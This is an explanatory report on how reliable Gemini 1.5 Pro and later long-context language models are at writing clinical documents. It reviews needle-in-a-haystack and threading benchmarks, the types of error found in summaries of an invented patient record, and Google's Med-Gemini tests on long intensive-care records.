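# Gemini 1.5 Pro and long-context models in clinical text generation: what the reliability evidence shows

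## Gemini 1.5 Pro, long inputs and the writing of clinical documents

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. Google announced it on 15 February 2024 and retired it in September 2025. It was the first widely available model that could take in a million tokens at once, which is well over a thousand pages. A doctor could, in principle, give it a patient's entire medical record and ask for a summary, a letter or a discharge document. This is called clinical text generation, in which a model writes medical documents from source material such as notes, reports, conversations or video. Other doctors act on these documents, so it matters how often they are wrong and in what way.

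A token can be a single character, part of a long word or a whole short one. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once, and in many models the reply has to fit into the same window as the input. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, faced this limit with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model with a 4,096-token window. They excluded every note of 3,500 tokens or more to leave the model room to finish its answer.

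Before February 2024, Gemini had a context window of 32,000 tokens, and the largest in any publicly available model was 200,000 (Google, 2024). In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis announced a standard window of 128,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and a preview of 1 million for a limited group of developers and business customers. By their count, a million tokens is over 700,000 words or 11 hours of audio. Gartenberg (2024) reports in *What is a long context window?* that the team at first aimed for only 128,000 tokens, until one of its researchers proposed a million as a more ambitious target. In those first months, anyone outside the preview had a window no larger than that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

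Google then quickly widened access to the larger context windows. On 14 May 2024 it moved the million-token window to public preview and started a waitlist for 2 million tokens (Hassabis, 2024, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*). On 27 June it opened the 2-million-token window to all developers (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*). That window holds over 1.4 million words, according to a count relayed by 9to5Google (2024). Google also reported at launch that the model found a planted passage in a long text 99% of the time, but this measures retrieval and is little evidence of how well the model writes.

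Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times, and in October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of a far stronger successor. Context windows of a million tokens or more are now common among Gemini models, according to Google's *Long context*, and long-context models are in everyday use.

### Why medicine wanted longer windows

Emergency doctors often have only a few minutes to read a new patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of notes, results and medications. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted every note available at the start of 730,968 emergency visits to one health system in Wisconsin between 2006 and early 2023. In 2006 the median visit came with 5 earlier notes. In 2022 it came with 359, which ran to 58,662 words or 98,308 tokens. Nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. For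 patients then admitted to a general ward, the median was 165,193 tokens.

Part of the growth comes from longer notes. The median outpatient note at Oregon Health & Science University went from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. But most of the growth comes from notes accumulating, because nothing is removed from the file.

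The Wisconsin figures allow a rough estimate of how many charts each window could hold. The median chart has about 1.68 tokens per word, slightly more than Google's rule of thumb for ordinary English, and Patterson and colleagues also give the share of charts longer than various well-known books. Putting the two together:

| Context window (tokens) | Clinical notes it holds (words) | Emergency charts too long for it, 2022 |
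|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | about 19,000 | 66–81% |
| 128,000 | about 76,000 | 36–55% |
| 1 million | about 597,000 | under 4% |
| 2 million | about 1.2 million | under 1% |

These token counts are approximate because they come from OpenAI's tokenizer, and Gemini's splits text a little differently. They are also low for a complete record, since they leave out laboratory and radiology reports and notes from other hospitals. Even so, increasing the context window from 128,000 to a million tokens raises the share of emergency patients whose whole record fits from at most two-thirds to nearly all.

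Developers of earlier systems had to shorten the record before giving it to the model. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Some researchers truncated the source text, at the risk of losing critical information. Others used one model to select key sentences and a second to rewrite them as a summary. This method handles long inputs well, but it tends to make errors in selection, and the second model has to interpret sentences without their context. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a more recent, related method in which a search step selects passages that seem relevant and the model receives only those. Long context windows made it possible to give the model the entire record instead, which is called full-context prompting.

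Long inputs are attractive for chart summaries because a summary is often meant to turn up something nobody thought to ask about, and a search works best when someone knows what to search for. Selecting passages to summarise is also already part of the clinical judgement.

### The documents and what they start from

A lot of this research is about discharge summaries. A hospital doctor writes one when a patient leaves, for whoever looks after the patient next, and draws on everything that staff wrote during the stay. For newborn intensive care, for instance, *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* lists as sources initial assessments, investigations, notes on ventilation, nutrition records, medication logs, nursing documentation and daily progress notes.

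Sometimes even that is incomplete. Rodrigues and Lopes studied MIMIC-III, a set of de-identified records from a Boston medical centre. The doctors' discharge summaries in their test set averaged 2,081 words, about the same as all the notes behind them combined (2,078). They suspect that the summaries contain information found nowhere else. If so, no model could reproduce those parts from the notes, however large its context window. The emergency department summary that Williams and colleagues studied is at the easy end of the range, as it starts from a single note of around 800 words.

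A chart summary covers the whole record, often many years of it, for a doctor who does not know the patient. This task comes closest to needing a million tokens. A referral letter draws on the same record but is selective, because the referring doctor is asking a specialist a particular question. That question may be known only to the referring doctor until someone types it in.

A visit note usually starts from a recording of the conversation between doctor and patient. The recording is seldom too long for the model, since a million tokens can hold 11 hours of audio and a fifteen-minute consultation takes up about 23,000. The difficulty is turning disorderly speech into a structured document. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat generating documentation from dictations, recordings or clinical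 data as a different task from summarization.

Plain-language reports rewrite a finished medical document so that the patient can follow it. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* started from the written protocol of a tumor board, a panel of specialists who discuss treatment in light of a tumor's genetics. The protocol is short, and a good plain-language version has to add information that is not in it, such as an explanation of what a mutation is.

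### Hallucination, inaccuracy and omission

An invented record of a four-day hospital stay will do to show how these documents go wrong.

> 3 March. Woman, 71, admitted with pneumonia. Penicillin allergy (rash). Takes bisoprolol 5 mg daily for atrial fibrillation. Started on doxycycline.
>
> 4 March. Chest CT: pneumonia in right lower lobe. Also a 9 mm nodule in left upper lobe; repeat CT in three months.
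>
> 5 March. Pulse 44. Bisoprolol reduced to 2.5 mg daily.
>
> 6 March. Pulse 62, no fever. Home today with two more days of doxycycline.

Suppose a model turns this into the following discharge summary:

> A 71-year-old woman with a penicillin allergy came in with right lower lobe pneumonia and recovered on doxycycline. She goes home on bisoprolol 5 mg daily and two more days of doxycycline. She will see a cardiologist in two weeks.

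The cardiology appointment is a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support. The dose of bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, is an inaccuracy, because the record gives the right dose and the summary misreports it. The missing nodule, which might be an early cancer, is an omission, clinically relevant information in the source that the output leaves out.

The summary reads well, and only a reader who checks it against the record would catch any of the three errors. The wrong dose appears word for word in the record, two days before it became outdated, and long records contain many outdated facts like this. The omission is the hardest error to catch because there is no sentence to check.

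Here, as in Williams and colleagues, an error is a hallucination only if the correct value is absent from the original text; otherwise it is an inaccuracy. Other researchers define hallucination differently. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on chart summaries from a tool built into their record software, and one summary had changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to "severe". The study counts this as a hallucination, but under the Williams definition it is an inaccuracy because the correct word was in the chart. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

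*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) describes these errors using two terms borrowed from search engines, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the output's statements that are correct, so any statement that the patient's data do not substantiate is a false positive and lowers it. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that reach the output, so omissions lower it. The invented summary makes about seven statements, of which five are right, so its precision is 5/7, or 71%. Recall depends on which facts the reviewer considers relevant, while the number of statements used to calculate precision is fairly firm. If the next doctor needs to know about the pneumonia, its treatment, the allergy, the new bisoprolol dose and the nodule, the summary includes three of the five, a recall of 60%. If a reviewer also wanted the pulse of 44, recall would be three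 of six, or 50%.

The text a reviewer compares the output with also affects what counts as an error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which concerns discharge instructions for patients, defines a hallucination as clinical information that an existing set of instructions neither contains nor implies. A true fact could therefore count against the model because the writer of those instructions left it out. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* objects to treating every addition to a patient report as an error, because patients need the added explanations.

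These counts don't measure how much each error matters. Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician score each error in 100 summaries by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The worst scored 6, in a summary that attributed the patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The scores were one physician's judgement, made after the main analysis, but they show that a low average can include a few potentially serious errors. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%, so it would be fair to call the summaries 90% accurate and also fair to say that two-thirds of them contain an error.

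### What a claim of reliability has to state

"Gemini 1.5 Pro summarizes patient records accurately" is too vague to test. To be testable, a claim of this sort has to state six things:

1. The model version, meaning one fixed release with its own identifier. "Gemini 1.5 Pro" covers several releases; gemini-1.5-pro-002 is one of them.
2. The task, including what source material the model receives.
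3. The length of the input in tokens.
4. The kind of error and its severity.
5. The patient group. This affects length too: in the Wisconsin data the median chart came to 138,972 tokens for patients of 65 and over, and 13,071 for those under 35.
6. Whether a clinician checks the output before anyone acts on it.

A testable version of the claim might be that fewer than one in twenty unedited discharge summaries written by gemini-1.5-pro-002 contain an error that could cause lasting harm, when the model is given all the notes from an adult hospital stay and they total between 50,000 and 150,000 tokens. A hospital could test whether this is true.

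Most of the list overlaps with the TRIPOD-LLM checklist of Gallifant and colleagues, which has items on the model's version, the task, the target population, the types of error and the level of human oversight. The checklist has no separate item for input length, which matters little for most medical studies but a great deal for those of long-context models. Published studies often omit even basic details. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Every paper named its model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and 35.8% gave the date the researchers used it. Papers published after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared in July 2024 did no better on either count, although five months was probably too short for the checklist to have had much effect.

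Each kind of available evidence establishes only some of the six items. Synthetic retrieval tests, in which researchers plant a fact in a long text and ask for it back, control the input length exactly but involve no clinical document. Google's medical benchmarks include medical tasks, but Google is testing its own model. Outside tests of clinical writing specify a task and measure the output, but often use short inputs. Rodrigues and Lopes, for example, included Gemini 1.5 Pro in their comparison but discarded every hospital stay whose notes exceeded 7,600 tokens, because the smallest models could not take longer inputs. That removed over half of the stays and meant that the comparison did not test Gemini's million-token window.

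Experiments on long patient records test the effect of length directly. Reviews by clinicians are the best source on how serious errors are, since deciding whether a missing nodule matters takes medical training. The sixth item, the human check, is the hardest to study in a laboratory, because a doctor reviewing summaries for a research project has time and a reason to look for mistakes. Researchers have to observe the tools in use to learn what happens on an ordinary shift.

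## Synthetic retrieval tests and the length a model can use

A model may accept a long input without being able to use all of it. To find out how much it can use, developers have mostly relied on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. A researcher hides one fact (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack) and checks whether the model can find it. One trial goes like this:

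1. Take a long text, such as a collection of essays, and cut it to a chosen length, say 100,000 tokens.
2. Write a sentence that has nothing to do with the text, such as "The code for the east wing locker is 4417", and insert it at a chosen depth, say 30% of the way through.
3. Give the model the whole text and ask for the code of the east wing locker.
4. Count the trial as a success if the answer contains 4417.

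The researcher repeats this at other lengths and depths and records the results in a grid of length against depth. The test is cheap because the researcher already knows the right answer and doesn't have to pay an expert to grade the responses. The researcher can also change the length while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with real patient records.

The 99% figure that Pichai and Hassabis reported when Gemini 1.5 Pro launched comes from this test and covers inputs of up to 1 million tokens. Google Cloud later reported more than 99.7% for text, video and audio, and said recall stayed as high at 10 million tokens of text, five times the largest window Google offered customers. It acknowledged that the test was internal. The launch post does not give the number of trials or a separate figure for the longest inputs, where failure would be most likely.

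Chroma's *Context Rot* disputes the common assumption, based on scores like these, that models handle long inputs as well as short ones. Chroma tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks such as copying out repeated words. The company sells search databases for AI systems, so it has some interest in the result.

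### Random strings instead of sentences

The most detailed independent retrieval test of Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from November 2024. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024), in *Needle Threading*, built haystacks with no meaning in them at all. Each one is a long list of pairs, and each pair consists of a key and a value, both of them random 32-character strings. The researchers gave these lists to 17 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, at 12 lengths from about 1,000 to 630,000 tokens. The main tasks were:

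- Single needle: given one key, return its value.
- Multiple needles: given up to 25 keys, return all their values.
- Conditional needles: return the values of all keys that contain a special character, such as an asterisk. The model has to discover for itself which keys these are.
- Threading: given one key, look up its value, which is itself a key elsewhere in the list, look up that key's value, and so on for up to 25 steps. Return the last value.

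These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Input length (tokens) | Single needle | Multiple needles | Conditional needles | Threading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 100 | 93.6 | 29.4 |
| 128,000 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 85.6 | 23.3 |
| 180,000 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 77.9 | – |
| 250,000 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 86.2 | – |
| 500,000 | 45.5 | 34.6 | 59.9 | – |
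| 630,000 | 30.9 | 30.0 | – | – |

The model almost always found a single needle in contexts of up to 180,000 tokens. Its performance then dropped quickly, and at the longest length it failed more than two-thirds of the time. Asking for many values at once made little difference.

The table understates the lengths for Gemini. Roberts and colleagues counted tokens with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Gemini's tokenizer cuts random strings into smaller pieces. A pair that takes about 50 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o takes 75 in Gemini 1.5. The longest haystacks were nearly 900,000 tokens when counted with Gemini's tokenizer, so the 30.9% was measured at almost the same length as Google's 99%.

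Each single-needle figure comes from 55 trials, five at each of 11 depths, so 30.9% means 17 successes. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 44%, but far below 99%. The other columns are less reliable at long lengths. A single run of one task on an expensive model could cost hundreds of dollars, and from 180,000 tokens upwards the researchers ran the multiple and conditional tasks on Gemini 1.5 Pro only once. The lack of repeat runs may explain why the conditional score rises between 180,000 and 250,000 tokens.

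They also tested a preview version, gemini-1.5-pro-preview-0514. Later releases such as gemini-1.5-pro-002 may have done better or worse.

### Effective context length

Roberts and colleagues reduced each grid to one number, the effective context length, which is the input length up to which a model still performs a task above a set accuracy, in this case 75%. For the single needle, they estimated accuracy between the tested points, drew the line where it equals 75%, and took the shortest length on that line. The result therefore depends on the depth at which the model does worst. They measured length in characters because tokenizers differ so much.

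Gemini 1.5 Pro's effective length was 315,000 characters, or 13% of the 2,472,000 its window could hold. It was 430,000 characters for ten needles at once, 220,000 for ten conditional needles and zero for threads of five steps.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's 315,000 characters was the longest single-needle result of any model in the study, although it was only 13% of the model's window. GPT-4o could use its entire window, but that window held only 214,000 characters. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could also use its entire window, which held 309,000. On this task, at this threshold, a window of 2 million tokens let users rely on about the same length of text as a window of 200,000.

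The estimate of 315,000 characters is rough. With only five trials at each depth, two misses are enough to bring a depth below 75%. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 3 of 55 needles at 180,000 tokens and 13 of 55 at 250,000, and the estimate falls between those two lengths. A few chance hits or misses could have moved it considerably in either direction.

The zero for threading has little to do with length. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed only 57.8% of threads correctly in haystacks of 1,200 tokens, a length at which it scored 100% on single-needle retrieval. At five steps, only GPT-4o (7,000 characters) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4,000) scored above zero. The prompt told the models to write only the final value, so they could not write out the intermediate steps.

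There are two ways to compare 315,000 characters with the length of a medical record, and they give different results. At Google's rule of thumb of four characters per token, 315,000 characters of ordinary English are about 79,000 tokens, which is less than the median emergency chart in Wisconsin (98,308). But the characters in the experiment were random strings, which took up about 255,000 Gemini tokens, more than most of the Wisconsin charts. Which comparison is right depends on whether the model's difficulty comes from the number of tokens or from the number of things it could confuse, and the experiment can't separate the two.

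A model that retrieves single facts reliably can still often miss at least one when a document needs many. Suppose a summary should contain twenty facts and the model finds each with a probability of 96.4%, its single-needle score at 128,000 tokens. If the misses are independent, the summary will include all twenty just under half the time (0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.48). At 99% per fact, it will include all twenty 82% of the time.

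### Why 99% and 31% can both be true

The locker sentence is easy to find because nothing else in the essays resembles it. The question also repeats its words, so a model can search for the one place that mentions a locker. In the largest haystacks of Roberts and colleagues, the needle is one of roughly 13,000 pairs that all look alike. Only its exact sequence of characters distinguishes it, so a model that gets a few characters wrong will retrieve the wrong pair or none.

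Some of the paper's own results support this explanation. An asterisk makes a key stand out a little, and at 630,000 tokens Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, found 54.8% of the asterisked keys but only 10.0% when it had to match exact keys. Gemini 1.5 Pro shows the same pattern at 500,000 tokens (59.9% against 34.6%), although each figure comes from a single run. The explanation can't be complete, because at 128,000 tokens and below both models did worse with asterisked keys than with exact keys. Claude 3 Sonnet found almost none of the asterisked keys from 64,000 tokens upwards, though it still matched over 90% of exact keys.

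A patient's record probably lies between the two kinds of haystack. The 9 mm nodule in the invented record above would stand out if the rest of the file were about heart disease. A potassium result from one particular morning would blend in, because a long hospital stay can produce dozens of nearly identical lines. Google's needle test on hospital records is therefore a better guide to how often Gemini 1.5 Pro would find a given fact in a chart than 99% or 31%, neither of which is an estimate of that rate.

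Roberts and colleagues also tested threading in real prose. They had an OpenAI model invent plausible events in Roman history, wrote them as linked sentences ("Event A and then Event B") and replaced sentences in Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* with these. The models did about as badly as with random strings, so at least for threading, the meaningless text had not caused the weakness. Following several threads at once was much harder in the prose, although the stronger models had managed it well among random strings.

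### Where the fact sits

A model may also find a fact more easily in some places than in others. In a 2024 paper, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that language models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, an effect now known as "lost in the middle" after the paper's title. In a chronological medical record, the middle would be the years between the first and most recent notes.

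The later evidence is mixed. Roberts and colleagues list five papers that report similar behaviour, a sixth that found it in some cases, and two that failed to replicate it. In their single-needle test, most models were less accurate when the needle was towards the middle, mainly in longer inputs. GPT-4o and AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large scored perfectly at every depth.

The results may disagree partly because the tests differ in difficulty. A position effect appears only when a model makes mistakes, so an easy test or a strong model won't reveal one. Length also mattered far more than position in the multiple-needle results. With a 2024 model and a long record, shortening the input would probably have helped more than rearranging it.

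Two related results look more important for medicine. When the models had to find every key with an asterisk, they did better if those keys were next to each other than if they were scattered. A request for everything in a chart about a patient's kidneys also involves finding scattered items. Almost all the models were also much better at following threads that ran forwards through the text than backwards, and in the Gibbon experiment they retrieved almost no backward threads. Many record systems list the newest note first, so a model following an illness from its first symptom to its diagnosis would have to work backwards through the text. The study did not test this on clinical notes.

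### Long-context scores in 2025 and 2026

These results are for models from 2024. Newer models have nearly solved the simple needle test, so developers now report harder tests, most often MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). As LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes it, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it has to reproduce the answer to one particular instance, such as the third of eight poems about the same animal. The right poem is hard to pick out because the other seven resemble it. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the table for the easiest version (two needles in 128,000 tokens) with 95.2%.

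The eight-needle version separated the models much more. *Long Context Benchmarks* compiled the scores in March 2026 and found that models with the same advertised window of a million tokens ranged from 24.5% to 76%. Since then they have risen fast:

| Model | Scores published | Medium-length inputs | Inputs near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | 36.6% |
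| Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 91.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 96.3% |

The first two rows come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the Gemini rows from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores are best compared within one company, because Google and OpenAI each run their own version of the test. "Medium-length" means 128,000 tokens for Google and 256,000 to 512,000 for OpenAI. Google's long score is for inputs of exactly a million tokens, while OpenAI's covers inputs of 512,000 or more. OpenAI also reports the best score across all reasoning-time settings.

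Even so, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months, on a much harder test than the one in Google's 2024 launch post. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long inputs. GPT-6 Astra closely preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. The Gemini models in the table are a generation behind Gemini 4, so their weak scores near a million tokens should not be counted against Gemini 4.

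Newer models are also better at following connections. In GraphWalks, a model receives a long list of links between points and has to name, for instance, every point it can reach from a given start in a certain number of steps. This resembles threading, except that the path branches. Anthropic (2026) ran the test on Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of today's Fable 5.2. Agentpedia reports that Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 threading results, but Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably have scored much lower, since it followed only 42.2% of threads in haystacks of 2,500 tokens, averaged over threads of 2 to 25 steps. Current models also write out their reasoning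 before they answer, which probably helps.

Context windows have stopped growing. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists 1 million for Gemini 4 Argon. All are smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million. Since 2024, models have instead improved in how much of the window they can use.

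A good score means little unless you know the context length at which it was measured. *Long Context Benchmarks* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which looked nearly perfect on needle tests because its context window, and so the test results, stopped at 256,000 tokens. The decline became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens.

Some newer tests measure more than retrieval. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, introduced one in which the model must combine information from several long documents and reason to an answer. In November 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had the best result on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, at 88.7%. The documents run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how well models handle the longest records.

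### What finding a planted fact leaves untested

A needle test measures whether a model can find a specified item in a long text. To write a discharge summary, the model must select which of several thousand statements the next doctor needs, without being told what to look for. In the invented record, the nodule matters far more than the pulse of 62 on the last morning. A model that retrieves either one perfectly on request could still leave the nodule out of the summary.

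A benchmark from Wisedocs, a company that processes medical records for insurance claims, gives some idea of how large this gap is. Its questions are about long, fragmented patient files. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* starts from the premise that someone reading a record of 150 visits needs to reconstruct what happened, and in what order, and understand what it means. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports how current models do on the harder questions. An answer passes if it is complete and no claim in it contradicts the record. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate, at 43.9%.

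The separate scores for accuracy and completeness help explain why so few answers pass. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but its pass rate was below the third-highest, 41.7%. If accuracy here is the share of answers that don't contradict the record, GPT-6.2 Sol must have left something out of more than half its answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most complete, at 64.8%, but passed only 41.7% of the time, so by the same definition nearly a quarter of its answers were complete but contradicted the record. A model that includes more information is less likely to leave something out but has more chances to make a mistake. Needle tests don't have this trade-off. In the multiple-needle task, Roberts and colleagues even ignored any values a model returned beyond the number requested.

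Models grade the MLCR answers, and Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes recalibrating how they assess completeness, accuracy and conciseness, so the scores depend partly on how strict the grading is. The questions also come from insurance work, where a complete answer may need details that a treating doctor would skip.

Needle tests also leave out contradictions. In the main tasks of *Needle Threading*, every key has exactly one value. A model that retrieves the old bisoprolol dose from the invented record has found a real fact but still made a dangerous error. MRCR comes closer because it contains several similar passages, but the model is told which one to return. In a chart, the model has to work out which dose is current. Even the latest note can be wrong, since a doctor may have copied in an old medication list without updating it.

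Dates cause similar trouble. A note may say "second day of antibiotics" or "scan last month", and the model has to work out the actual date from the date of the note. If someone copies "second day of antibiotics" into the next day's note, it becomes wrong. Threading tests whether a model can connect distant pieces of text, but each link is an exact match between two strings. In a clinical record, "the nodule", "LUL lesion" and "the finding on the March CT" may all refer to the same thing.

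Needle tests also always contain a needle, so a model never has to report that something is missing, which doctors often need to know. The invented patient should have a repeat CT in three months. If she returns a year later, the most useful sentence in a chart summary might be that nobody did the scan. No passage in the record states this, so the model can only conclude it after checking the whole record. A retrieval failure here does more damage than an ordinary omission, because if the scan did take place and the model overlooks the report, the next doctor will read that it never happened.

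## Google's own medical tests of Gemini models

In April 2024, two months after announcing Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google published *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Med-Gemini, a family of Gemini models with extra training on medical data. Google ran the models on 14 medical benchmarks and reported the best results to date on ten of them. Its tests included a needle-in-a-haystack test on real hospital records.

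No single model earned all these results. Med-Gemini is four models, each based on a different version of Gemini:

| Model | Based on | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Exam questions, difficult diagnoses, genetics questions |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Writing summaries and referral letters |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Long hospital records, videos, some medical images |
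| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Nano | Questions about heart tracings |

Only Med-Gemini-M 1.5 is a long-context model, and it wrote none of the documents that doctors graded. Its extra training used medical images with their labels, captions and reports, but no long patient records, so its results on hospital records are probably close to what plain Gemini 1.5 Pro would have achieved with the same prompts.

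### One mention in a very long record

Doctors often list a patient's past and present conditions, which is slow when the record is long. Saab and colleagues turned part of this job into yes-or-no questions about whether the record shows that the patient has had a particular condition, symptom or procedure. They wrote 200 of these questions about 44 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, each with more than 100 notes. The records ran from 200,000 to 700,000 words, or roughly 340,000 to 1.2 million tokens at the Wisconsin ratio of 1.68 tokens per word. The researchers wanted to compare GPT-4, but the average record was far too long for it.

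Each condition appears only once in the record, and the mention doesn't always mean the patient had it. One note records that a patient received an antibiotic "for concern of UTI/sepsis". The doctors suspected sepsis but hadn't diagnosed it, so the right answer for sepsis is no. The test requires some judgement as well as retrieval.

The researchers built the questions with the help of an older program of Google's:

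1. The program marked every mention of a medical problem in the records.
2. It applied hand-written rules to decide whether the patient really had each problem.
3. The researchers kept only problems with a single piece of evidence. From these they drew 100 that the program had judged present and 100 that it had judged absent.
4. Three physicians read the evidence for each problem and voted. The majority said yes in 121 cases and no in 79.

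Med-Gemini-M 1.5 answered in two steps. The first prompt contained the whole record and one worked example, with instructions to quote every passage related to the condition. The second contained only those quotations, with instructions to sort them into confirmations, denials, strong indications and mere mentions, then answer yes or no. In the published example, which concerns hypothermia, the model quoted a line that names the condition and also "Oral temp 93.7" (34.3 °C), which implies it.

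Its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.76. The older program scored 0.85 and 0.73. Saab and colleagues also report F1, which combines the two scores: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These scores allow an estimate of how many mistakes each method made:

| Method | Conditions found | Conditions missed | False alarms | Wrong answers (of 200) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | 92 | 29 | 27 | 56 | 0.77 |
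| Older program | 88 | 33 | 16 | 49 | 0.78 |
| Always answering "yes" | 121 | 0 | 79 | 79 | 0.75 |

The counts assume that precision and recall refer to the conditions patients had, which the paper doesn't state. The older program's scores suggest that they do. It marked 100 conditions as present, while the physicians accepted 121. A method that marks too few conditions as present should have higher precision than recall, as this one did. If the scores referred to absent conditions, its recall would be higher than its precision.

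Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.75, because "yes" is the right answer to 121 of the 200 questions (precision 0.605, recall 1). That score is well inside the confidence interval for Med-Gemini's F1, 0.68 to 0.84. However, F1 favors this strategy because it gives no credit for a correct "no". Med-Gemini answered about 144 questions correctly, compared with 121 for always answering "yes", so it did extract real information from the records, though it made many mistakes.

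The abstract describes this result as state of the art. The results section more accurately calls it "on-par" with the older program, and the researchers did not count the health-record test among their ten state-of-the-art results. Matching the older program was still an achievement, because its developers had to write rules by hand and would have to write more to cover new conditions, whereas Med-Gemini needed only a prompt with one example.

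The test's design probably favors the older program, because a condition it missed could not become a question. The design may also understate Med-Gemini's accuracy. The physicians saw only the evidence that the older program had extracted, so if Med-Gemini found an indirect sign elsewhere in the record, the researchers could have marked a correct "yes" as a false alarm.

The 76% recall falls between the 99% from Google's launch test and the 31% that Roberts and colleagues measured with random strings. If a chart summary needed five facts that each appeared only once in the record, and misses were independent, it would contain all five about a quarter of the time (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). Most important conditions appear many times in a record, so an ordinary summary should do better.

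Saab and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show whether the model missed the 29 conditions because it never found the relevant passages or because it found and misjudged them. These failures would need different remedies. They also give no results by record length or by where in the record the mention appeared, so readers cannot work out an effective context length for this task or tell whether a 200,000-word record was any easier than one of 700,000.

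### An ungraded chart summary and some short videos

Saab and colleagues also show Med-Gemini-M 1.5 summarising a man's medical record and answering questions about it. This is the paper's closest example to the task that most needs a long context window, but it is a single demonstration with no error count.

One of the answers shows why a count would have been useful. Asked about the man's pneumonia in January 2019, the model reports that his blood cultures grew nothing and that wound cultures from a later hospital stay grew a staphylococcus. It then suggests that this bacterium may also have caused the pneumonia. But the later stay was for a leg infection in July 2022, three and a half years after the pneumonia, and the answer offers no other evidence for the link. A hurried reader could conclude that the staphylococcus caused the pneumonia, which no doctor had established. Saab and colleagues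 write that anyone who wants to use such a tool would first have to study how often it makes clinically significant errors.

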